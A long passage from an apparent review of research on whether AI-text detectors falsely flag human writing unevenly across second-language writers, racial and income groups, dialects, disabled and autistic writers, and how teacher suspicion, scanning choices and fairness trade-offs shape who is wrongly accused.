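In a larger and more informative test, Pangram ran its detector on 25,021 texts by second-language writers, including the 91 TOEFL essays, and flagged eight of them (0.032%). By the usual statistical standard, this is significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01%, although Emi writes that it is "not significantly higher". At the general rate, Pangram should have flagged two or three texts, and the chance of flagging eight or more is about 0.4% if the texts are independent. However, seven of the eight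 came from one collection, and the evidence for a higher rate would be weaker if only one or two students wrote them. Even so, an error rate of about 1 in 3,000 is far below any in the 2023 study.

Independent evidence on the leading commercial detectors is less direct. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero had an FPR of at most 0.3% on admissions essays, which limits how high the rate could be for any large group within the sample. If a quarter of the essays came from second-language writers and every false flag fell on them, their FPR would be at most 1.2%. This limit applies to GPTZero's strictest setting. Counting "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts as flags raised the FPR about tenfold, so the disparity could be much larger under that looser standard. Applicants to an American master's degree also tend to write English well, so their essays are weak evidence about error rates for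 beginners.

### Comparisons that control for the task

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, avoid one weakness of the 2023 comparison by using essays on the same two questions, a smoking ban in restaurants and the importance of part-time jobs. Their 2,569 writers were mostly learners of English in Asia. The data include each writer's level on the CEFR, a European scale of language proficiency, and language environment (whether English is a native, second or foreign language for the writer). Li and Wan had 12 language models write matching essays in imitation of these writers, then ran ten publicly available detectors on all the essays.

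Accuracy varied significantly with proficiency for all ten detectors and with language environment for nine. Li and Wan warn that detectors may unfairly penalize some groups, but seven of the ten were least accurate for native speakers, so the results don't simply confirm the 2023 charge. Binoculars, for example, was about 90% accurate for native speakers and about 94% to 95% accurate for learners at each level. There were only 73 native speakers, so their results are less certain than the learners'.

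Accuracy is also a poor measure of false positives here, because the collection had 12 machine-written essays for every human one. Most of the differences that Li and Wan found could come from detectors missing essays in which a language model was imitating a certain kind of writer. The study is good evidence that proficiency and language environment affect detectors, but it does not show that detectors falsely flag learners more often.

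In their main experiment, Al Ali and colleagues measured false positives directly, using Czech texts. They compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' writing was less predictable than the children's, whereas Liang and colleagues found the reverse in English. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to learners' mistakes, which are common in Czech because its words change form so much.

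The study found no consistent bias against learners in any of three detectors. On samples of 100 texts, Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the children's. With samples of that size, the true gap could be as large as about four percentage points. The researchers built the other two detectors themselves, and one was wrong so often that its results are weak evidence about products a school might buy.

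The results from that detector also show that an apparent disparity can come from something other than language. It first flagged 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native speakers'. The researchers traced the gap to a special space character in the native speakers' files, which the detector had apparently treated as a sign of human writing. When they replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 58% of the native speakers' essays. The same kind of problem could affect any comparison between collections from different sources, including the one in the 2023 study.

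### Editing by people and by machines

Another way to separate style from other differences is to compare two versions of the same text. Park and colleagues compared 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers with versions revised by native-speaking professional editors. The topic and author stay the same, so a change in score must come from the editing. If detectors simply penalized non-native style, editing should reduce the number of flags.

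Editing lowered the share of documents flagged by only some of the 13 non-commercial detectors. On documents from before ChatGPT, it cut the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker variant of DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The paper also gives a second set of figures for the same period, in which MAGE's share falls from 21.9% to 8.9% and Fast-DetectGPT's rises from 24.7% to 30.1%. The direction of each change is therefore more certain than its size.

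MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. A researcher who pays for help with English may therefore be less likely to be falsely flagged by one detector but more likely to be falsely flagged by another, without knowing which one a journal uses.

Park and colleagues' study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot measure a disparity between native and non-native speakers. Log-rank, which flagged every original document, might well flag every native speaker's paper too. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. The company has an interest in how editing affects detector scores, although the mixed results do not clearly favor its services.

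Many writers now get this help from a language model instead, and newer detectors often flag the result. In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) summarize their earlier study of letters in a dermatology journal, which compared authors from three Asian countries with authors in the US. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After a language model polished the letters for readability, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background.

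The detectors treated polished letters from both groups alike, but second-language writers have more reason to polish their writing. Karr and colleagues found that GPTZero and Pangram flagged many AI-improved abstracts, and they warn of a further risk for learners who use AI to translate. In 2023, Liang and colleagues worried that second-language writers might have to use AI to enrich their vocabulary to avoid a false accusation. With many newer detectors, using AI this way could lead to an accusation, even where the rules allow help with language.

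*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on academic abstracts written by people, by language models, and by people whose text a model had improved. The most accurate detector was also the most biased, and non-native speakers and certain disciplines were disadvantaged more. If this held generally, a school that bought a more accurate detector would get a less fair one. But even if accuracy and bias were unrelated, there would be a one-in-three chance that the most accurate of three detectors was also the most biased. Pangram's figures suggest that a detector can be accurate and still have only a small disparity between groups, though these figures come from the vendor.

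### What survives of the 2023 charge

The charge of bias against second-language writers holds for the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, at least on short exam essays. Their results also give good reason to distrust any tool that relies mainly on predictable wording and has no published results for second-language writers. Plagramme's 23% figure shows that a more recent commercial detector can also have a large gap. An audit of 16 detectors found that English-language learners' essays were more likely to be flagged, so the problem is not confined to one set of TOEFL essays.

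The charge that detectors are biased against second-language writers no longer holds for detectors in general. The published disparities are small or undetectable for Pangram, and for Turnitin on texts of at least 300 words. GPTZero's low error rate on the TOEFL essays is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure a disparity because there is no matching figure for native speakers. Most of this evidence comes from the vendors, which is a reason for outside tests, but the 2023 figures are not a good substitute. It would be a mistake to tell a student today that a detector is wrong about most second-language writers without knowing which detector was used.

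Such a test would need far more essays than the 2023 study used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an FPR of 1% and one of 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 human texts from each group, ideally on the same questions and of the same length. Most schools could not collect that many, but they could ask a vendor for results on texts by second-language writers that are as long as their assignments. Emi's figures show that a vendor can produce such results, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test.

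A detector with equal error rates for both groups can still lead to unequal accusations if a deployer scans one group's work more often. Emi warns that teachers may scan second-language students' work more often because they unconsciously suspect these students of dishonesty. Suppose a teacher scans every essay by second-language students but only one in five by native speakers. With the same false positive rate for both groups, second-language students who do their own work will get five times as many false flags per essay written. Scanning everyone's work or choosing essays at random would remove this difference. A more accurate detector would make false flags rarer, but second-language students would still get five times as many.

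## Error rates by race, income, dialect and disability

Few collections of writing record the author's race, family income or disability, so researchers know less about detectors' errors on these groups than on second-language writers. Some collections of school essays do. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, combined three public sets of persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 41,743 essays, each labelled with the student's gender, race, economic status and English-language-learner status.

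The researchers ran 16 detectors on the essays. These were versions of ten publicly available programs, so they were not 16 independent tests, and they did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. In a preliminary test, the researchers measured how often each detector scored a machine-written essay higher than a human-written one. Guessing would get this right half the time. Six detectors did worse than that, while the best, Desklib, got 99.4% of pairs right.

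A simple comparison of groups could mislead, because the groups overlap (most of the learners came from poorer families) and their essays may differ in length. Stowe and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate the effect of each attribute while holding constant the other attributes, as well as essay length and perplexity. Testing four attributes on each of 16 detectors gave 64 results. The researchers gave most weight to results that chance was very unlikely to explain (p below about 0.00016) and in which the attribute supplied more than 5% of the regression's power to predict the detector's errors. Only 12 of the 64 met both conditions.

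| Attribute | Results meeting both conditions | Whose essays the detector tended to flag more |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | 4 of 16 | Learners (4) |
| Economic status | 5 of 16 | Better-off students (3), poorer students (2) |
| Race | 2 of 16 | White students (1), non-White students (1) |
| Gender | 1 of 16 | Girls (1) |

The results for learners were the most consistent. With the other factors held constant, ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners' essays and two were significantly less likely to. Most gaps were small. Before adjustment, the average scores of learners and other students differed by 0.05 or less for 13 of the 16 detectors. The largest difference was 0.18, for a version of DeTeCtive, and the difference for Desklib was 0.001.

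These estimates could be too low or too high. They could be too low because holding perplexity constant removes any part of the gap that arises because learners' wording is easier to predict, and that part also contributes to wrongful flags. They could be too high because more than half of the learners' essays may have come from a collection called ELLIPSE, which contains no essays by other students. If ELLIPSE essays differ in topic or file formatting, that difference could appear in the regression as an effect of learner status. In Al Ali and colleagues' Czech study, a special space character created a misleading gap of this kind.

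The results for economic status are weak evidence that detectors in general favour poorer students. Eight detectors were significantly more likely to flag better-off students, and five were significantly more likely to flag poorer ones. But all three of the larger results against better-off students came from a single program, BiScope, in versions that differed only in their training texts, and one of those versions had done worse than guessing in the preliminary test.

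The researchers first compared White students with all other students and found little difference. They then looked at six racial groups separately and found that most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag essays by Black students. No group's average differed from the rest by more than 0.10. This second comparison did not control for other factors, so the result for Asian and Pacific Islander students could partly reflect how many of them were English learners.

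Stowe and colleagues also report that more accurate detectors tended to be less biased, with a correlation of about −0.49. In the earlier three-detector study, by contrast, the most accurate tool was the most biased. Neither result is firm. With 16 detectors, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant by the usual standard, and the bias index used here also counts errors that essay length and perplexity predict.

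### The claim about non-White learners

Stowe and colleagues split the essays into 16 groups, one for every combination of the four attributes, and compared each group with all the other essays. By their count, seven detectors over-flagged non-White learners and only one over-flagged White learners. They conclude that race and gender matter more than the regression had suggested.

The count of seven seems one too high. The paper's table shows a significant difference for Binoculars in only one group of non-White learners, poorer boys, whose essays it flagged slightly less often than the rest.

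There were also far more essays by non-White learners (9,443) than by White learners (1,221). Each set was spread over four groups, so the average group had about 2,360 essays in the first set and about 305 in the second. If a detector flags half of all essays, a group of 2,360 has to differ from the rest by about 4 percentage points to pass the paper's test of significance, while a group of 305 has to differ by about 12.

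Three of the six remaining detectors had gaps of only 3 to 8 points for non-White learners, and the study would probably have missed gaps that small among White learners. The other three had gaps of 10 to 16 points, large enough that some might have shown up in the smaller groups too. One of those three was the DeTeCtive version that also over-flagged a group of White learners.

Sample size therefore explains part of the contrast, but how much cannot be determined from the study. Comparing White and non-White learners directly would be a better test than counting significant results. The comparison would also have to account for where the essays came from, since ELLIPSE contains 6,011 essays by non-White learners and 471 by White learners.

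### Dialect and disability in the BAID benchmark

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more kinds of writers. Its benchmark has 208,166 pairs, each made up of a human-written text and a machine-written version of it. The researchers work for Superhuman, which later agreed to buy GPTZero. They tested the open detectors Desklib, E5, Radar and ZipPy.

The precision and recall figures in the main results are for the human-written class. Recall is the share of human-written texts that a detector correctly labels as human, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of texts labeled as human that people actually wrote. The table below converts recall into false-positive rates for Desklib.

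| Human-written texts | Number | Desklib's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by White students | 4,000 | 14% |
| Essays by Black students | 3,800 | 13% |
| Essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students | 2,988 | 18% |
| Essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students | 184 | 35% |
| Essays by students with disabilities | 3,996 | 19% |
| Essays by students without disabilities | 3,400 | 16% |
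| Short texts in standard American English | 8,070 | 65% |
| Short texts in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 10,000 | 74% |
| Short texts in African American Vernacular English | 19,180 | 80% |

Stowe and colleagues also tested all four of these detectors on essays from ASAP 2.0, the same collection BAID used, so BAID's essay figures do not independently confirm their findings. The comparison does show how much the results depend on the method. In BAID, Desklib flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of other students', while Stowe and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups' average Desklib scores. One possible reason is that Basu and colleagues used Desklib's default threshold, whereas Stowe and colleagues set their own from a sample of essays.

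Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 35% rate for American Indian and Alaska Native students, because with 184 essays the true rate is probably between 28% and 42%. The rate may still reflect something else about those essays, such as the assignments the students were answering. Stowe and colleagues had 208 essays from this group and found no significant difference for any detector, but they warn that the group was too small for this to be evidence of fairness.

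Detectors differ in whether they wrongly flag disabled students' essays more or less often than other students' essays. Desklib flagged disabled students' essays 3 percentage points more often and Radar 1 point more often, while ZipPy flagged 74% of them and 85% of other students' essays. Because ZipPy wrongly flagged most human-written essays in both groups, it is useless in a school regardless of the gap. The disability label also covers every kind of disability, so the average could hide a large effect on students with one condition.

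The dialect texts were also short and informal, which makes the effect of dialect hard to isolate. Desklib's error rate rose from 14% for White students' essays to 65% for short texts in standard English, and the two dialects added a further 9 to 15 points. Most of the increase therefore came with short, informal writing. The further increase may not be due to dialect either, because the African American English texts came from social media and the Singlish ones from text messages.

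Text length can strongly affect a detector's results. ZipPy, which measures how well a text compresses, flagged 84% of boys' essays but only 2% of the short texts in African American English, because short texts give it little to measure. E5 flagged human-written Singlish messages far more often than machine-written ones (65% against 9%).

A minimum length, such as Turnitin's 300 words, would exclude most of these short texts, so BAID is more relevant to a platform that scans comments than to a school that scans essays. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would need texts of the same length on the same subject, ideally by people who write in both dialects.

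### Posts on autism forums

Some autistic writers suspect that detectors misclassify their writing as AI-generated because of its style. To test this, Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, one per person. They took the posts from 13 forums about autism and, for comparison, 12 popular forums where people also write long personal accounts. They excluded from the comparison group anyone who had also posted in the autism group.

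The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism-forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, cutting each to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts. With other features of the text held constant, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

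Perplexity was about the same in both groups, so predictable wording does not explain the gap. Chambers and Kelley suggest that autistic writing may combine repeated or stock phrases, which lower perplexity, with unusual wording, which raises it.

The study used only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to detect GPT-2 text, so it is weak evidence about current products. A classifier trained on GPT-2 output flagged nearly all of Jabarian and Imas's human passages, which shows how much the accuracy of this kind of software can vary with the type of writing. Some of the Reddit posts date from as late as 2024, and a few may actually have been machine-written.

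The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. Some people on the autism forums are not autistic, and some on the general forums are. Such mistakes usually make a gap look smaller than it is, and Chambers and Kelley suspect the true difference is larger. But they did not match the posts by topic, so a detector that reacts to the subject of autism, or to the way people ask for advice about it, could produce a gap unrelated to how autistic people write. They kept the data private because others could misuse it.

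### Whom people suspect

These studies all measure what software does with a text, but a person decides whether to accuse a student, and that person usually knows whose work it is. In *The Dawn of the AI Era*, a survey for the non-profit Common Sense Media, Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024) asked American teenagers whether a teacher had ever flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated when it was not. Twenty percent of Black teenagers said yes, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of White teenagers. The question went to 771 teenagers aged 13 to 18 whose teachers had mostly allowed or mostly forbidden AI. Probably fewer than 250 of them were Black, so the 20% could be off by five points or more, but the difference from the other groups was statistically significant.

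Klein (2024) reports in *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* that experts see two possible explanations for the disparity, unfair software and biased educators. The audits give little support to the first. Most of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were less likely to flag Black students' essays, and in BAID, Desklib's rates for Black and White students were almost equal. Neither study tested the products that teachers used in 2024, which may behave differently. But 27% of the teenagers who reported a false accusation said that nobody had put their work through detection software, so some of the accusations apparently rested on a teacher's judgement alone.

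Other explanations are possible. The survey records what teenagers believe happened, and no one checked whether the accusations were false. Black teenagers were also more likely to say that teachers had asked them to use AI for writing, editing or organizing their thoughts (27%, compared with 11% of White teenagers). Some may have used AI in a way they thought was allowed but their teacher did not. The figures are more than two years old, and the ten key findings of Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) do not update them.

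Experiments can test for suspicion directly by changing the supposed author but not the text. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed American adults human-written press releases, each under the name and photograph of an invented freelancer. They had edited half of them by hand to sound more like AI, with wordier sentences and rarer words.

Participants thought that AI had written 42% of the pieces under men's names and 35% of those under women's. The difference appeared only in the pieces with the AI-like edits. Participants suspected AI in 37% of the pieces attributed to Black men and 40% of those attributed to White men, which was not a significant difference. The rate was 42% for men with East Asian names and 35% for men with names typical of White Americans.

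The East Asian result was significant in a simple analysis but not in one that also accounted for writing style. The fuller analysis may only have estimated the gap less precisely. Its result does not show that style caused the gap, because every participant saw both groups of names in both styles. Basu and colleagues cite another experiment, on college applications, which also found that an applicant's nationality and ethnicity influenced suspicion of AI use.

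Participants put their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100 when they thought a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure that AI had. Beyond this effect of suspicion, Kadoma and colleagues found no difference in hiring between groups. Their participants were members of the public judging strangers, so we can't infer from the lack of a difference between Black and White freelancers how teachers treat students they see every day.

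Stowe and colleagues also tested human judges. Three people with experience in deepfake detection each read between 231 and 318 texts, half by students and half by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were right between 45% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, and showed no significant bias on any of the four attributes. Stowe (2026) calls humans "inaccurate but even-handed" in *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, on the website of Pindrop, the detection company where he works.

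Three annotators are too few to support that conclusion. One annotator's rates for better-off and poorer students differed by 18 percentage points, but the samples were so small that the difference was not statistically significant. The annotators also judged essays by strangers, whereas a teacher's opinion of a student may influence how the teacher judges the student's essay.

Teachers may be somewhat better at spotting AI than these annotators, depending on the task. In UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, teachers shown pairs of essays picked out the one by ChatGPT about 70% of the time. This is easier than spotting AI in a pile of homework, because the teachers knew that exactly one essay in each pair came from a machine. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Do teachers spot AI?* that neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably identify ChatGPT's texts among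 student essays, and that both groups were too confident in their judgements.

### When suspicion decides who is scanned

Teachers often suspect AI use before they turn to a detector. In *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), an interview study, ten educators relied on intuition to identify AI use and three used detectors. An instructor quoted in *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) had run an assignment through two detectors but added that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector".

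If teachers scan only the work they find suspicious, bias in their suspicions can lead them to scan some groups' work more often, as described earlier for second-language students. Suppose that a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% for everyone and that its errors are independent. A student whose teachers scan 7 honest assignments has about a 7% chance of at least one false flag, and a student whose teachers scan 22 has about a 20% chance. Scanning Black students' work about three times as often would therefore be enough to match the teenager survey's figures for White and Black students, though no one has shown that this happened.

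There is still a reasonable argument for selective scanning. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, scanning everything at a false-positive rate of 1% produced about 9.5 false flags. If a teacher instead scans only the 100 most suspicious essays, and 25 of those are machine-written, the detector produces fewer than one false flag on average, and about 97% of its flags are right, up from 83%. But selective scanning misses the 25 machine-written essays the teacher did not suspect.

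Scanning only suspected essays makes flags more reliable only if the teacher's suspicions are well founded. If the teacher chooses no better than chance, only about 5 of the 100 essays will be machine-written, and 83% of flags will still be correct. Fewer students will be falsely flagged than if the teacher had scanned everything, but all of them will be students the teacher already doubted. The teacher may also treat a flag as independent confirmation when the detector has reacted to the same stiff or formulaic prose that aroused the suspicion.

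Some groups of students may have their work scanned more often even when no individual is suspected. A Center for Democracy & Technology survey, reported in eSchool News' *Despite guidance, generative AI remains a challenge for educators* (2024), found that 76% of licensed special-education teachers regularly used a detector, compared with 62% of teachers without that licence. If the teachers who use detectors all scan equally often, special-education teachers' students would have their work scanned about a fifth more often than other students.

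Students with disabilities also use AI more than their peers do. Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites figures of 73% and 63%. A higher rate of flags among students with disabilities therefore doesn't prove that a detector is biased. Some of the flagged students may have used AI without committing misconduct, for example where the school has approved an AI tool as a support.

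Income may also affect who gets caught. According to Education Week (2024), nearly half of the teachers in a Center for Democracy & Technology survey agreed that students who use school-provided devices are more likely to get into trouble for using AI, and low-income students rely on those devices more. The survey recorded teachers' impressions and did not count disciplinary cases.

To find out whether its problem lies in the software or in the choice of whom to scan, a school would need to record every scan, including those that flag nothing. It could then compare how often teachers scan each group's work and how often those scans lead to a flag. A difference in flag rates would be harder to interpret than a difference in scanning rates, because it could come from a biased detector, from real differences in AI use, or from teachers needing less reason to scan some students than others.

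## Why errors fall unevenly and whether they can be evened out

A detector can make more errors on one group's writing than on another's without any information about who the writers are. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, and people differ in how predictably they write.

### Why predictable writers get flagged

A sound test of a text's origin would compare two probabilities: the chance that a language model would produce the text, and the chance that a person would, given the same task. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

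likelihood ratio = P(text | machine) / P(text | human)

A ratio of 100 is strong evidence for a machine, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Suppose a model and a person each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain conventional sentence. The ratio of the model's chance to the person's is 1. A stranger sentence has a 1 in 100 million chance of coming from the model and a 1 in 10 billion chance of coming from the person, so its ratio is 100. Only the second sentence is suspicious. But a score based on the model's probabilities alone ranks the first as more machine-like, because the model is 100 times as likely to produce it as the second.

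Perplexity scores reflect how likely a language model is to produce a text, but leave out how likely a person is to write it. Any language model can supply the first probability, but nobody has a good estimate of the second, which depends on who is writing and for what purpose. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that this omission makes the scores penalize polished human prose. A careful writer who follows the conventions of formal English produces predictable text, and a learner with a small vocabulary may do so too.

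Smirnov tested this by comparing formal and informal human writing. An unbiased score would rank the formal text as more machine-like in half the pairs. Log-rank did so in 91%, the average log-probability of the words in 68%, Binoculars in 45% and Fast-DetectGPT in 33%. The last two compare a text's predictability with a baseline, which partly replaces the missing probability. When Smirnov gradually introduced such a baseline, the bias against formal writing shrank steadily to zero.

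Learners' limited vocabulary makes their text easier to predict, but their mistakes make it harder. According to Liang's dissertation, the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged in the 2023 study were more predictable (had lower perplexity) than the others. Whether learners get more false flags than native speakers may therefore depend on how many mistakes they make.

Smirnov corrected the grammar of learners' English essays while keeping their content and length almost unchanged. The corrections raised a trained detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the effect on writing by fluent native speakers. Editing newspaper articles that were already clean barely changed the score, so editing alone did not cause the rise. Correcting the grammar of a learner's essay that scored 0.4 could therefore push it past a threshold of 0.5.

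Other trained detectors can respond differently. In Park and colleagues' study, professional editing led two trained classifiers, MAGE and RADAR, to flag a smaller share of manuscripts and a third, RoBERTa, to flag a slightly larger share. The editors changed more than grammar, so the two experiments are not equivalent.

### The trade-off between fairness and new models

Smirnov's broader claim is about trained classifiers, which do not calculate perplexity directly. Such a classifier usually starts as a general language model that converts each text into a long list of numbers. Smirnov took a model not trained for detection and averaged these lists separately for machine-written and human-written texts. Smirnov calls the direction from the human average to the machine average the typicality axis. Texts with more predictable wording generally lie further toward the machine side.

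A simple classifier built on this untrained model could detect text from language models that were not in its training data. It ranked a machine text above a human one about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a fully trained detector and 50% for guessing. Most of what full training added helped only with text from models included in the training data. When Smirnov compared machine and human texts that were equally typical, the trained detector's success on other models fell from 85% to 58%.

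If a detector catches new models because their text is typical, it will also flag people who write typically. Across 56 deployed detectors, Smirnov found a rank correlation of −0.85 between success on new models and fairness to formal writers, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. One detector, built on the 2020 language model ELECTRA, had to flag 69% of formal human writing from outside collections to catch 90% of text from new models.

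The correlation probably overstates the trade-off. Smirnov excluded 20 detectors that did poorly on both measures, which makes fairness and accuracy look more opposed among the rest. No detector did well on both, but fakespot came within 0.005 of the fairness cut-off and ranked new models' text almost perfectly. Stowe and colleagues found that better detectors tended to be less biased, although they compared groups of students, whereas Smirnov compared formal with informal prose.

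The 69% figure also comes from a demanding case, in which the detector was tested on unfamiliar models and unfamiliar human writing at once. When the machine and human texts came from the same kind of source, the ELECTRA detector wrongly flagged only 13% of the formal human writing when set to catch 90% of the machine text.

These errors may also have causes other than typicality. Smirnov also built a detector that used only short sequences of letters and did not measure predictability, and it flagged 90% of formal newspaper articles at its own threshold. Any detector trained on informal human writing might make similar errors on formal texts, because their formality alone would distinguish them from the human examples it learned from.

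### Commercial detectors and formal prose

The leading commercial detectors make far fewer errors on formal writing than Smirnov's account suggests. In the tests described earlier, Pangram flagged almost no older scientific abstracts or passages by professional authors. GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in Karr and colleagues' study. In the admissions cycles before ChatGPT that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero falsely flagged at least one essay for an average of 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%.

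These results do not disprove the trade-off, because a detector with a low false-positive rate may miss more text from new models. The detection rate of Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors, for example, collapsed on one later model. But a vendor can retrain its detector on text from each new model instead of relying on what carries over from old ones. It can also train on formal human writing, which Smirnov identifies as the only way around the trade-off that worked. The trade-off therefore matters most for free detectors that nobody updates, and for any detector in the weeks after a new model appears.

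Garland offers a more general argument that some groups must suffer high error rates. For any detector and any group of writers,

group's FPR ≥ detection rate − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the group's writing and machine text. If the detection rate is 90% and TV is 0.80, at least 10% of the group's own work will draw a flag, however good the engineering. If TV is 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and imposes no limit.

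The formula is correct, but nobody has measured TV for any group of students. In the main example, Garland assumes that 10% of students write at a distance of only 0.05 from machine text. A detector that caught 80% of machine text would then falsely flag at least 7.5% of all honest work. By the same reasoning, if a detector has that detection rate and an overall FPR of 0.3%, at most 0.4% of students can write within 0.05 of machine text.

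Published error rates can also give a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 0.35% of machine-written passages when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. Sampling error aside, TV for those genres and models must have been at least 0.99. This is good evidence that most human writing in their test was distinguishable from machine text, but it does not rule out a high error rate for a small group whose writing was not in the sample.

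### When the assignment changes the score

Groups also write under different conditions. Someone taking a language exam has less freedom over structure than a blogger, and a scientist must follow a journal's format. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested how instructions alone affect scores. Four systems, each using a different language model, wrote Russian texts on 45 tasks under three sets of instructions. The study compared texts by the same system on the same task, so their origin did not vary.

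Kirichenko scored the texts by four methods: an index of style features, a trained classifier, the average log-probability of the words, and a language model that rated each text against a rubric. Compared with neutral instructions, telling the system to avoid typical features of machine writing lowered the style index by 1.8 points out of 100 and the classifier's probability by 0.09, and made the wording less predictable. These three changes point towards human writing, but the language model's rating rose by 0.5 points out of 100, which points towards machine writing.

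These shifts are small, and the classifier's result covers only one genre. The shifts can also have superficial causes. Without the formatting features, the style index rose by 2.0 points instead of falling, so the avoidance instructions had apparently made the layout less machine-like but the rest of the style more machine-like. When Kirichenko removed the bold markers from one document without changing a word, six versions of the classifier all switched from a confident "machine" verdict to "human". The software that prepared the texts had used bold type to tell headings from paragraphs.

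A machine wrote every text in this comparison, so the comparison does not show how much instructions would change human writers' scores. The avoidance instructions also asked for the same change that three of the methods found. The result for a third set of instructions, a strict editorial brief, is more relevant to schools. The brief raised the style index by 3.3 points and the classifier's probability by 0.05 compared with the neutral version. If strict instructions affect people the same way, some of the gaps between groups may come from what each group has to write.

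Kirichenko's classifier also flagged human-written formal academic articles more often than other human texts. Its median false positive rate across the tests was 6.6% for these articles, compared with 3.8% for all human writing. All the formal texts were scientific articles, so the tests can't separate the effect of formality from that of subject. The gap is far smaller than the ones Smirnov reports, but in the same direction.

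### Fairness standards that conflict

Even with good measurements, people must choose what to equalize. One option is the false-positive rate, so that honest writers in each group face the same risk of being flagged. Another is the detection rate, so that people who submit machine-written work are equally likely to be caught in each group. A third is the reliability of flags, so that a flag is equally likely to be right for each group. When the share of machine-written work differs between groups, no imperfect detector can equalize all three.

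Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 essays to a detector that has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% for both groups. Language models wrote 5% of group A's essays and 30% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 50 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 270 |
| Students' own essays | 950 | 700 |
| False flags | 9.5 | 7 |
| Flag reliability | 83% | 97% |

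The detector meets the first two standards but not the third. A flag on an essay from group A is about seven times as likely to be false as one on an essay from group B (17% against 2.5%). Lowering the reliability of group B's flags to 83% at the same detection rate would mean raising that group's FPR to about 8%, which would produce 57 false flags instead of 7 without reducing group A's. Raising the reliability of group A's flags to 97% would instead require an FPR of about 0.12% for that group, and the stricter threshold would probably also catch less of the group's machine-written work.

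The conflict follows from the formula for flag reliability. With base rate b, detection rate d and flag reliability r, the false-positive rate f has to be

f = d × b/(1 − b) × (1 − r)/r

If two groups have the same d and r but different values of b, they cannot have the same f unless the detector makes no false flags or catches nothing. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out this result for tools that predict reoffending. *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017) proves a related theorem. Smirnov compares the typicality problem to these theorems, but it is a separate problem, because the theorems apply to any imperfect detector when base rates differ, even one that ignores style.

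Base rates can differ widely between groups. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that its false positive rate differed between the two groups. If 0.8% of honest applicants in each group received a false flag, at most about 1.2% of the flagged international applicants and 2.1% of the flagged domestic ones would be innocent. The difference in reliability is small because false flags were rare and machine-written essays were common.

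When detectors are used to accuse people, equal false-positive rates across groups seem the better priority. A student who wrote her own essay has a fair complaint if her background makes a false flag more likely. Making flags equally reliable across groups would help whoever has to weigh them, but it could expose honest members of one group to more false flags because others in that group use AI more. Lowering the false-positive rate for everyone reduces this conflict, whereas equalizing a high rate only spreads the errors more evenly.

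### Better training examples and higher thresholds

One remedy is to train a detector on the human texts it mistakes for AI writing. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the vendor does this. After an initial round of training, the developers run the detector on a large pool of human writing and collect the false positives. They have a language model write a similar text to match each one, add both texts to the training data, and train the detector again. Features that the two texts share then no longer help the detector tell human writing from machine writing.

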